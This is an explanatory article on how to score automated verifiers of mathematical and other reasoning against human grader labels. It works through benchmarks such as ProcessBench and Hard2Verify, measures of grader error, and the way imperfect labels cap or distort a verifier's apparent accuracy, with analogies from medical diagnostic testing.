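# How to score automated verifiers that may be better than their human graders

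## What does it mean to grade a verifier against human labels?

An automated verifier is a program that judges the correctness of a piece of work, such as a mathematical solution, some code or the record of an AI agent's actions. Developers of language models use verifiers to choose among candidate answers and to supply the reward during training, so a verifier's mistakes can pass into the systems they build with it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such mistakes, groups verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers compare the final answer with a key. Execution-based checkers run the response, for example a program against its unit tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that read the response and judge it.

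Model-based verifiers are attractive because they can judge work that has no answer key or test. That also makes them hard to score, because someone has to know the right verdict before anyone can count how often the verifier reaches it. Researchers usually ask human graders for verdicts and use them as reference labels, which are the verdicts treated as correct when scoring the verifier.

### Critics, reward models and step labels

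The simplest model-based verifier is a general language model prompted to act as one, often called a critic. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, gives such models a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs. The model's task is to review the solution paragraph by paragraph and return the number of the paragraph with the earliest error, or −1 if it finds none.

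The other common design is the process reward model (PRM), which developers train specifically to score the steps of a solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) describes the basic form as a model that takes the problem and the steps so far and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the latest step. Some newer PRMs write a critique of the step before scoring it, which makes the two designs harder to tell apart. The training labels may come from automated procedures or from people. The best-known human-labeled set is PRM800K, for which annotators checked model-written solutions one step at a time.

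Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives an example of the output of a PRM it trained on PRM800K. In the problem, neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on a lawn, take away a third of them, paint those white, bring them back and later add 18 more pink ones. The second step of the solution counts 18 pink and 6 white flamingos after the repainting, but there are 12 pink and 6 white. The PRM scores the four steps 0.99, 0.23, 0.68 and 0.94. A threshold turns these scores into a verdict. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted location of the error, and counts a solution with no such step as correct. Under that rule, the PRM correctly places the error in the second step.

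The last two scores in that list are high even though both steps carry the wrong count forward and the solution ends at 30 instead of 24. Those high scores aren't obviously wrong, because a later step can do correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and people may reasonably differ on whether to call that step correct. Zheng and colleagues avoided the dispute by recording only the earliest error in each solution.

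A step label is either a verdict on one step or the index of the first wrong step. ProcessBench uses the index, counted from 0, and marks a solution with no errors as −1. The graders, who had doctoral-level training in mathematics, counted miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications as errors. Checking the final answer against a key would have taken far less work, but it would have missed wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. On problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level collection, the graders found a wrong step in 51.8% of the solutions whose final answer was right.

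### One item worked through

One ProcessBench problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote a five-step solution.

| Index | What the step asserts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360° | True |
| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208° | True |
| 2 | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | False |
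| 3 | cos(−28°) = cos 28° | True in itself |
| 4 | n = 28 | False, a consequence of step 2 |

The identity in step 2 lacks a minus sign, since cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The error matters because cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos 28° is about +0.88. A correct solution could use cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives cos 208° = cos 152°, so n = 152.

The graders labeled this item 2, so a verifier gets credit only for outputting 2. An output of −1 would mean that it missed the error. An output of 4 might mean that it detected that 28 cannot be right but did not find where the solution went wrong. Zheng and colleagues print a critique of this solution by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. The critique tests the identity at θ = 30°, gets √3/2 on one side and −√3/2 on the other, and returns 2. A PRM would get the same credit if step 2 were the first to score below its threshold.

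### From labels to a score

Suppose graders have labelled 100 solutions, 40 as flawed and 60 as sound. A verifier flags 30 of the flawed ones and 6 of the sound ones. In 24 of those 30 flawed solutions, it also names the step the graders marked.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of flawed solutions that the verifier flags | 30/40 = 75% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of sound solutions that the verifier flags | 6/60 = 10% |
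| Precision | Share of the verifier's flags that fall on flawed solutions | 30/36 = 83% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of recall and the share of sound solutions passed | (75 + 90)/2 = 82.5% |
| ProcessBench F1 | Harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions (right step named) and accuracy on sound ones | 2 × 60 × 90/(60 + 90) = 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that is possible | (0.84 − 0.528)/(1 − 0.528) = 0.66 |

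Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. The verifier and the graders agree on 84 of the 100 solutions, 30 that both call flawed and 54 that both call sound. But the graders flag 40% of solutions, so a verifier that flagged 36% at random would still agree with them on 52.8% on average (0.36 × 0.40 + 0.64 × 0.60). Kappa subtracts that 52.8% and rescales the result so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

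The F1 in ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. In most machine-learning papers, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which would be 79% in this example. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking on harder mathematics, calls a harmonic mean of the two accuracies "Balanced F1" to avoid the confusion. The harmonic mean is preferred to a plain mean because it is low when either accuracy is low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every sound solution in the grade-school part of ProcessBench but located the error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones. The plain mean of those two accuracies is 57.8%, which looks like modest competence, while the F1 is 26.8%.

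Even so, similar F1 scores can come from quite different behaviour. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 75.8 on ProcessBench for a PRM with 14 billion parameters, with 74.7 on the grade-school problems and 75.3 on the Omni-MATH ones. On the grade-school problems, the PRM correctly judges 62.3% of flawed solutions and 93.4% of sound ones, while on Omni-MATH it correctly judges 72.5% and 78.3%. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a verifier would want both percentages, because a missed error and a false alarm rarely do equal harm.

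Another weakness of precision is that it depends on how common errors are. If only 4 of the 100 solutions were flawed, a verifier with the same 75% recall and 10% false-alarm rate would raise 3 correct flags and 9 or 10 false ones, and its precision would drop from 83% to about 24%. Benchmarks tend to contain a much higher share of flawed items than that, so a verifier's precision on a benchmark may not match its precision in use.

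The wording of the task also affects the score. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5's balanced accuracy at finding the first error was 70.6% when the prompt asked for the index directly, and 76.7% when the prompt asked for a verdict on every step and the researchers took the first step it marked wrong.

The meaning of "positive" also varies between papers. Gupta and Joshi use it for a verdict of "correct", so a verifier that accepts a wrong response produces a false positive. In the table above, the same event is a missed error and lowers recall. Defining recall and false-alarm rate by what the verifier flags as an error avoids the ambiguity.

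### The circularity

Calculating any of these measures requires knowing which solutions are flawed and which are sound, and in practice the graders' labels substitute for that knowledge. The problem this causes for a good verifier follows from three premises.

1. A verifier's score is its agreement with the graders.
2. The graders make mistakes.
3. Where the graders are mistaken, a correct verdict disagrees with theirs.

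A verifier graded against human labels loses a point when it corrects a grader's mistake and gains one when it repeats the mistake. If the graders mislabelled 5 out of 100 solutions, a verifier that judged all 100 correctly would score 95, while one that matched every human label would score 100.

The first premise is true by definition, and some researchers adopt it openly. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) defines a verifier's quality as its agreement with a "human oracle". An oracle here means a source that is always right, so under this definition a verifier cannot be better than the people it is scored against.

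The second premise is empirical, and few people who build benchmarks would deny it. Zheng and colleagues warn that ProcessBench may still contain inaccurate error locations, especially on Olympiad-level problems, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

The third premise, that a correct verdict must differ from a mistaken label, is true by logic. But a verdict can differ from a mistaken label and still be wrong. If the graders in the cosine problem had accepted the false identity and marked step 4, where the wrong answer appears, a verifier that correctly returned 2 would lose a point. So would a verifier that wrongly returned 3. Both verifiers get the same score on this problem, so a list of disagreements with the graders can't be read as a list of the graders' mistakes.

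Human labels are still useful when a verifier is much weaker than its graders, because nearly all of its disagreements with them are its own errors, so agreement is a fair measure of accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model that located 15.5% of errors in grade-school arithmetic, for example, scored low because of its own mistakes. Agreement becomes unreliable as the verifier approaches the graders' accuracy, because a growing share of the remaining disagreements may be the graders' errors, and the score doesn't show how large that share is. Training a PRM on human labels can also inflate its score. If the annotators who labeled the training data tend to overlook the same things as the graders who labeled the test data, the PRM can learn to overlook them too and be marked correct.

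Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) described the problem in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, before today's verifiers existed. They point out that treating human annotations as the truth implicitly assumes that people are better than any model trained on those annotations. They distinguish the probability that a model's label matches the true label, which nobody observes, from the probability that it matches the label the human annotators settled on (by majority vote, for example), which can be measured. They think many benchmarks have confounded the two. Agreement among annotators doesn't show that their label is correct, since two people can give the same wrong answer.

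### Agreeing with people and being right

A verifier's agreement with people is therefore separate from its correctness, and which matters depends on the task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists agreement with people and factual discrimination as separate tests for a model-based judge, along with its usefulness inside a larger system.

On matters of taste, a verifier can only be graded on how well it agrees with people. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) takes the human votes behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where people compare the answers of different models, as the gold standard for how well models suit human preferences. That is sensible, because which of two pleasant replies is better depends only on what people think of them. But people differ. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models a label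 as a noisy reading of a true label, but allows the true label to vary between annotators on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, so an annotator in the minority on such a task has not necessarily made a mistake.

For a proof or a calculation, agreement is at best evidence of correctness. The answer to the cosine problem would not be 28 even if every grader said it was. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) propose that judges comparing two responses should consider first whether each follows the instructions, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and only then whether people like its style. They argue that graders under time pressure can put style ahead of correctness on hard problems and favour the longer or more plausible response. Scoring a verifier against such labels would reward it for sharing that preference.

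User intent falls between these cases, because a single human label can combine a judgement that is up to people with an observation they can get wrong. Rosset and colleagues count a web agent's task as complete if a reasonable user would consider it done. Suppose someone asked for a table through one booking site and the agent booked it through another. Whether that is good enough depends on what the person wanted, so human judgement is the proper standard. But verdicts of this kind also depend on plain facts, such as whether the agent added a warranty that nobody had asked for. A grader who misses the warranty in a long series of screenshots has made a mistake, and a verifier that catches it is right whatever the label says.

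## How reliable are human error labels?

The argument against scoring verifiers by human labels depends on how often those labels are wrong, but few benchmarks include a measured error rate for their graders. Researchers usually describe how they collected the labels and report how often the graders agreed, and readers have to infer the labels' accuracy from that.

### How ProcessBench got its labels

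Zheng and colleagues drew the problems for ProcessBench from four public collections: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (Olympiad level). Twelve open models wrote the solutions. The graders had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial, but even with doctoral-level mathematics they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. So the researchers gave them reference solutions and answers, but still told them to check every step.

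Three graders labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth grader and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same label. They discarded a solution if no three of the five graders agreed, and about 30% of solutions dropped out during annotation. The table shows how quickly the graders agreed on the remaining solutions.

| Source of problem | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: needed a fifth grader | Sound: first three agreed | Sound: needed a fifth grader |
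|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

Graders agree less often on flawed solutions than on sound ones, partly because agreeing on a flawed solution requires them to pick the same step out of eight or nine. On a sound solution, they only have to agree that nothing is wrong. Two graders who both reject a solution but name different steps count as disagreeing.

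The figures also suggest that disagreement was concentrated on certain solutions. If every grader had the same independent chance of giving the eventual label on every flawed Omni-MATH solution, that chance would have to be about 76% for the first three to agree on 47.8% of the solutions that reached a consensus. A fourth grader would then settle about 35% of those solutions and a fifth 17%, and about 10% of all flawed solutions would end without a consensus. The fourth grader actually settled 25.6% and the fifth 26.6%, and the discard rate over the whole benchmark was about 30%. A better explanation is that nearly every grader located the easy errors but graders disagreed about where the hard ones were.

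### What the filters removed

A better verifier would also have the most room to show its advantage on those hard solutions. Suppose graders reach a consensus on 70 of 100 solutions. Two verifiers are both right on 95% of those 70, but on the other 30 the first is right 50% of the time and the second 80%. Over all 100 solutions, their accuracies are 81.5% and 90.5%. On a benchmark that drops the disputed solutions, both score 95%.

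Dropping disputed solutions is still reasonable, because some may have no single right label and the remaining labels are probably more accurate than the dropped ones. But it means a ProcessBench score describes performance only on errors that human experts can agree about.

Zheng and colleagues also removed solutions whose final answer was wrong although the graders had passed every step. If the reference answer is right, such a solution must contain an error that the graders missed. These cases made up less than 1% of the solutions and came mostly from the Olympiad-level problems. Removing them was reasonable because their labels were known to be wrong, but it also removed the most direct evidence of how often the graders missed errors.

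The filter can't catch an error that graders missed in a solution with the right final answer. All 1,179 solutions that ProcessBench labels as sound have a correct final answer, so a wrong answer can't reveal an overlooked error in any of them. The graders could also see the reference answer, which gave them less reason to suspect an error when the solution's answer matched it. There may therefore be more unknown misses than the small number of known ones suggests.

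Both filters are common. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied them to scientific and logical reasoning and discarded about 15% of solutions. Their annotators could read each other's reasons and revise their labels over two rounds before the final vote, and all three agreed on 76.4% of the remaining solutions. Such exchanges can correct mistakes but can also persuade an annotator to give up a correct label, so a lower discard rate doesn't by itself mean more accurate labels. The earlier *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) discarded about 20% of its step-label data by removing annotators with low agreement and problems that annotators had called ambiguous.

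### Repeated review in Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* contains far fewer solutions, but much more work went into grading and reviewing each one. Three frontier models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote its 200 proofs, divided into 1,860 steps, while attempting 80 problems from recent Olympiads. The 52 graders, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, had the official solutions and could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models. After grading, every proof went through three rounds of review. Grading took an average of 90 minutes per proof and review took 63, for a total of more than 500 hours.

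Grading 200 proofs for 90 minutes each takes 300 hours, and reviewing them for 63 minutes each takes another 210. The sum of 510 hours matches the stated total if the 63 minutes cover all three rounds, at about 21 minutes per round. A reviewer who spends 21 minutes on a proof that took a colleague 90 minutes to grade is probably checking the colleague's annotations rather than grading the proof from scratch.

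This kind of review catches some grading mistakes well. If a grader rejected a step because a theorem's conditions were not met, the reviewer can check those conditions. The reviewer can also notice when a grader didn't follow the instructions. An error the grader overlooked is harder to catch, because no comment marks it and the reviewer has seen that a colleague passed the step. The official solution helps more if the proof follows the same route than if the model has found its own.

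*Hard2Verify* does not appear to report how many labels each round changed or how often the graders agreed. A final round with no changes would show that the reviewers had stopped finding mistakes, but some could remain.

A few such mistakes could matter a good deal, because the graders passed so few proofs. The published results correspond to 42 proofs labeled sound and 158 labeled flawed. GPT-5, used as a verifier, flagged six of the 42. All six may be false alarms, or some of the proofs may contain errors that people missed in four rounds of review. The labels can't show which, and each flag counted as a false alarm adds 2.4 percentage points to GPT-5's false-alarm rate.

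### Why agreement is not accuracy

When two graders give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so their agreement rate sets a minimum for their error rate. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, had two qualified mathematicians independently grade 180 model-written solutions, most of them proofs. The two agreed on whether to accept a solution 89.4% of the time. One of them was wrong in each of the other 10.6% of cases, so their average error rate was at least 5.3%.

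The graders agreed much less often on where a solution went wrong. When both rejected a solution, they named the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time, and steps at most one apart 76.9% of the time. If each flawed solution has exactly one correct answer for the first wrong step, then by the same reasoning their average error rate in finding it was at least 23.6%. The sample overrepresented solutions that received mixed verdicts from an automatic verifier, so graders may disagree less often in ordinary use.

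*IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, shows a similar pattern. Several people graded answers to the same 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgements. The pairs agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained incorrect logic. The researchers expect their regular graders to be more reliable, since each knows the subject of their own question better. Even so, the lower figure is the more relevant one for step-level verifiers, which have to judge the logic.

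High agreement between graders doesn't limit how many errors they both miss. Suppose each of two graders finds 80% of errors. If they miss errors independently, both miss only 4%. If the same 20% are too subtle for either of them, both miss that 20% and they never disagree about an error.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* splits a labelling error into parts caused by the difficulty of the item, the grader's lasting tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. Adding graders averages out the effects of fatigue. It averages out lasting tendencies only if the graders differ in them, but the ProcessBench graders had similar education, the same tutorial and the same reference solutions. The difficulty of an item affects every grader, so adding graders doesn't remove its contribution to the error.

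Language models are becoming another shared influence on graders. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts could see an AI-generated judgement before choosing a grade. Two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions and settled their differences by discussion. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded proofs, the researchers began showing graders summaries by the OpenAI model o4-mini after several hundred proofs. They found no significant change in how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the graders', and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias. This check is useful, but it can't rule out a small effect. If graders rely on a model, a related verifier can get credit for overlooking the same errors that the model missed.

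### Measuring what graders miss

Measuring a grader's recall directly requires work whose errors are already known. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes this kind of quality control for PRM800K. The researchers marked the wrong steps in some solutions themselves and checked that their labelers consistently flagged them. This can screen out careless labelers, but it doesn't test them on errors that the researchers would miss too. The 20% error rate that Gupta and Joshi cite for PRM800K suggests that many mistakes got past the screening.

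*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports how accurately one annotator identified wrong labels on photographs. The annotator did not see any model's verdict, and some of the images were controls whose correct labels the researchers knew. On these controls, the annotator accepted 29% of the wrong labels and rejected none of the correct ones. One person's results on photographs are weak evidence about proofs, but a similar imbalance there would not be surprising, because a grader needs a specific objection to flag a step but can pass it just by not finding one.

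*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring graders' recall on written reasoning. One of its five datasets contains 452 arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a strict grammar. Two experts, or three for law, marked each sentence that seemed false, illogical or misleading. In surgery, both experts flagged 598 sentences, and only one flagged another 479. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58 for surgery, 0.66 for Lojban and between 0.51 and 0.53 for law. These values are modest compared with the 0.84 that annotators of computer-use agents reached on a related measure in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026).

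The researchers set the disputed sentences aside and gave a sample of the rest to new experts.

| Field | New graders | Flawed sentences they flagged | Sound sentences they flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Majority vote of three clinicians | 90% of 39 | 8.5% of 129 |
| Lojban | One expert | 87% of 98 | 1.2% of 83 |
| Law | One expert | 82% of 196 | 3.6% of 223 |

The new graders missed between 10% and 18% of the flawed sentences, all of which at least two earlier experts had flagged. These sentences probably contained the more visible flaws, so the graders' recall on all real flaws is likely to be lower.

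In the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians with internet access spent a median of 29 minutes per question evaluating GPT-4's answers to 319 exam questions. On 97 questions, neither of the two assigned clinicians chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the answer key was wrong, or British and American practice differed, so they excluded those questions from scoring.

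On the remaining 222 questions, new clinicians flagged only 44% of the flawed answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, two models from early 2025, each flagged about 78%. The researchers had chosen the questions because GPT-4 tended to get them wrong, so 44% is not a typical rate for doctors. But the results show that a verifier can already have much higher recall than the individual experts available to grade it.

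Graders' expectations can also change their labels. Partway through the work, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did poorly on these questions. The one clinician who worked on the whole set agreed with the answer key 45.6% of the time before hearing this and 57.6% of the time afterwards. The other clinicians' agreement with the key did not change significantly.

Errors seem especially easy to miss when the conclusion is right. In another part of the study, programmers reviewed arguments about whether a piece of code worked. When an argument reached the wrong verdict, two programmers described the same flaw 59.6% of the time. When an argument reached the right verdict for a faulty reason, that rate fell to 26.4%, and in most cases only one of the two programmers noticed a flaw. Some of that drop may reflect ambiguity about what counts as a flaw. Still, the result is a reason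 for caution about ProcessBench's sound labels, which all belong to solutions with correct final answers.

### Three kinds of wrong label

A label can mislead because the grader missed an error, marked a correct step as wrong, or followed a convention that another competent person would not. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which concerns errors in medical text, similarly distinguishes between annotators who miss information, those who assign the wrong label, and those who hold a different view.

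Most of the evidence so far is of errors that human graders overlooked, and researchers who build automatic graders have noticed them too. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares an automatic proof grader with human experts on 840 solutions. The automatic grader and the experts gave each model similar average grades, with correlations of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The researchers also saw signs that the automatic grader could pick up nuances people might overlook, though they still recommend using it alongside human graders.

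Human graders also mark correct work as incorrect, though less often in these measurements. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests an automatic checker of translations from ordinary mathematics into a formal language. In one dataset, the checker accepted three translations that humans had labeled incorrect. Expert reviewers found an ambiguous source or a faulty label in all three cases and would have labeled two of the translations correct. They also found defective translations that had been labeled correct.

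A grader may reject a valid proof because it doesn't resemble the reference solution. The instructions for *Hard2Verify* and *QEDBENCH* (2026) both warn against this. For *QEDBENCH*, 48 experts graded university-level proofs, and when two disagreed, a third expert decided.

Disagreements over grading conventions are harder to classify, because neither grader has misunderstood the mathematics. Suppose a proof correctly states that a function is one-to-one and relies on this fact, but gives no reason for it. Whether the missing reason counts as an error depends on the grading instructions, as does whether a later step is one when it reasons correctly from an earlier mistake.

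| Set of labels | True claim without a needed justification | Valid deduction from an earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (Zheng and colleagues) | Error | No label, since only the first error counts |
| *Hard2Verify* | Error if it is an unfounded leap | Error |
| *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* | No error, if the correct solution is still within reach | Error, like every step after the first major mistake |
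| *The Open Proof Corpus* | Acceptable up to a stated level of omission | No step label, only a verdict on the whole proof |
| *QEDBENCH* | 0.9 out of 1 if the lapse is only one of exposition | No step label, only a score for the whole proof |

Some datasets use finer rules. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, a later step counts as wrong if it relies on an earlier error, but not if it ignores or corrects that error.

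Where graders mark an error can also depend on convention. When a proof omits an entire case, no written step contains the mistake. Graders for *Hard2Verify* must then mark the last step, where the proof is presented as complete. Someone without that instruction might mark the step that lists the cases. Both have noticed the same gap, but a benchmark that compares step numbers counts one of them as wrong. Some of the disagreement over location between the mathematicians in the study by Fang and colleagues may have this cause, in which case the 23.6% overstates how often they were mistaken.

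*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) offers a way to separate these cases. An automatic screen picked out 344 of 1,749 fact-checking benchmark items as possibly ambiguous or mislabelled, and the researchers then read the verifier's reasoning on each. They called an item mislabelled only if both reviewers found the reasoning correct and saw nothing debatable in it. Under a rule like that, a verifier that flags a true but unproved claim would not count as having caught a grader's mistake if the graders were tolerating omissions. It has applied a stricter standard than the graders did, and adding the graders' standard to its prompt may remove the disagreement.

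## What do wrong labels do to a verifier's score?

The effect of wrong labels on a verifier's score depends on whether the verifier makes the same mistakes as the graders. The effect is easiest to calculate when the two sets of mistakes are independent given the truth. The verifier is then just as likely to catch a real error that the graders missed as one they caught, and just as likely to flag a sound step that they wrongly flagged as one they passed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption formally.

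### The formulas for independent mistakes

Five quantities determine the apparent score.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Prevalence: the share of steps that really contain an error |
| h | The graders' recall |
| f | The graders' false-alarm rate |
| v | The verifier's true recall |
| g | The verifier's true false-alarm rate |

The apparent recall is the share of the graders' flags that the verifier repeats:

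apparent recall = [p·h·v + (1 − p)·f·g] / [p·h + (1 − p)·f]

The denominator is the share of all steps that the graders flag, made up of the real errors they catch, p·h, and the sound steps they wrongly flag, (1 − p)·f. In the numerator, p·h·v is the share of all steps that are real errors flagged by both the graders and the verifier. The other term, (1 − p)·f·g, is the share that are sound steps flagged by both, and these false alarms count as successes for the verifier.

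The apparent false-alarm rate is the share of the steps passed by the graders that the verifier flags:

apparent false-alarm rate = [p·(1 − h)·v + (1 − p)·(1 − f)·g] / [p·(1 − h) + (1 − p)·(1 − f)]

Here the denominator adds the errors that the graders miss to the sound steps that they pass. The term p·(1 − h)·v covers real errors that the verifier catches and the graders miss, which count against the verifier. The term (1 − p)·(1 − f)·g covers its real false alarms, which are sound steps that the verifier flags and the graders pass.

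Both formulas are weighted averages of v and g. In the first, the weight on v is the share of the graders' flags that are right. In the second, it is the share of the graders' passed steps that contain an error. So if a verifier flags a larger share of errors than of sound steps, any independent label mistakes will lower its measured recall, raise its measured false-alarm rate, or both.

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows that independent mistakes in the labels can raise precision as well as lower it. A verifier whose flags are mostly false alarms will sometimes flag a sound step that the graders also wrongly flagged, and those flags count as correct.

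### A perfect verifier

Suppose a set of solutions has 1,000 steps, of which 200 contain real errors. The graders catch 160 of the errors, miss 40 and wrongly flag 40 of the 800 sound steps. Their recall is 80%, their false-alarm rate is 5% and their accuracy is 92%. They flag 200 steps, which happens to equal the number of real errors, so their mistakes can't be detected from the total.

Verifier A is perfect. It flags the 200 real errors and nothing else. Of the 200 steps that the graders flagged, it flags 160, so its apparent recall is 80%. It also flags 40 of the 800 steps that they passed, so its apparent false-alarm rate is 5%. The graders are wrong on all 80 steps where it disagrees with them, but these disagreements lower its apparent accuracy to 92%.

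These figures change with the prevalence of errors, even if the graders' own recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

| Real errors per 1,000 steps | A's apparent recall | A's apparent false-alarm rate | A's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.1% | 17.4% | 87.5% |
| 200 | 80.0% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| 20 | 24.6% | 0.4% | 94.7% |

When errors are rare, even a small false-alarm rate among the graders can make most of their flags wrong. If 20 of 1,000 steps contain errors, the graders catch 16 and wrongly flag 49 sound steps. A perfect verifier agrees with only 16 of those 65 flags, so anyone who trusted the labels would think it missed three out of four errors. When errors are common, wrong labels raise the verifier's apparent false-alarm rate more, because missed errors make up a larger share of what the graders passed. *Hard2Verify*, whose graders rejected 158 of 200 proofs, is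 closer to this case.

### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem, because they often score a new diagnostic test against an older one that also makes mistakes. They call the older test the reference standard. Their term for recall is sensitivity, and specificity is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, simulated a new test that was better than its reference. The new test had a sensitivity (recall) and specificity of 90%, the reference had 80% and 70%, and 30% of patients had the disease. When the two tests made mistakes independently, the new test's uncorrected scores were below its true ones. The formulas above give it an apparent false-alarm rate of about 19% and an apparent recall of about 53%, far below the reference's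 true recall of 80%.

Graders who overlook errors but seldom flag sound work are like a medical test that misses infections but rarely reports false ones. One such test is culture, the standard test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection found in Southeast Asia and northern Australia. Laboratories try to grow the bacterium from a patient's samples. A positive culture is close to conclusive, but a negative one is not. Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, illustrate how this affects a new test's score with 1,000 infected and 1,000 uninfected people. Culture detects 600 of the infections and raises no false alarms. Scored against culture, a new test that is right 95% of the time in both groups has an apparent recall of 95%, but its apparent false-alarm rate is 31% instead of 5%, because the infections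 it detects that culture missed count as false alarms.

They then reanalysed data on 320 patients in Thailand. Scored against culture, the best of four blood tests had a false-alarm rate of about 27%. A statistical model that allowed for infections missed by culture put the rate at about 2% and estimated that culture had detected only 60% of cases. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the patients' records also suggest that culture missed many infections. Of the 201 patients without a positive culture, 34 had other strong evidence of the disease, nearly always characteristic abscesses in the liver or spleen. Even if those 34 were the only missed cases, culture would have missed 22% of infections.

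### A verifier that copies the graders

Verifier B, scored on the same 1,000 steps, tends to be wrong where the graders are wrong. It flags 144 of the 160 errors they caught and none of the 40 they missed. It also flags 36 of the 40 sound steps they wrongly flagged, and no other sound steps.

| | Verifier A, true | Verifier A, apparent | Verifier B, true | Verifier B, apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
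| Recall | 100% | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 92% | 90.8% | 98% |

B is less accurate than the graders, yet it scores higher than A, a perfect verifier, on every measure computed from the graders' labels. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help, because B's extra agreement with the graders does not come from chance. Cohen's kappa with the graders is still higher for B (0.94) than for A (0.75).

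Foody's simulations show the same reversal. In one simulation of 1,000 cases, a classifier is right 80% of the time and the reference is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the classifier's apparent accuracy is 74%. If the classifier repeats all 100 of the reference's mistakes and makes another 100 of its own, its apparent accuracy is 90%. In another simulation, the classifier is right only half the time and the reference is wrong in 30% of cases. The classifier repeats all of the reference's mistakes, so it disagrees with the reference in only 20% of cases and appears to be 80% accurate.

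Even partly shared mistakes can raise a score considerably. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test detects half of all infections and never raises a false alarm, while the new test detects 80% of infections. The new test's apparent recall, which is measured only on the infections the reference detects, is also 80% if the two tests make mistakes independently. If the tests have a correlation of 0.4 among infected people, the apparent recall rises to 96%, although the new test detects only 64% of the infections the reference misses.

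### The ceiling

If a verifier's mistakes are independent of the graders', its expected apparent accuracy can't exceed the accuracy of the labels, provided that the graders are right more often than wrong on both flawed and sound steps. A perfect verifier, such as A, reaches this limit, which is 92% here. Apparent recall has no such limit, because a verifier that flags every step gets 100%. But if a verifier raises no false alarms, its expected apparent recall can't exceed the share of the graders' flags that are right. That share is 80% here, the same as the graders' recall, but only because they happened to miss as many flawed steps as they wrongly flagged sound ones.

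Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, describe the ceiling as a general obstacle to validating new medical devices. A device's measured accuracy cannot exceed that of the imperfect reference it is compared with, which is most troublesome when the device is meant to improve on that reference.

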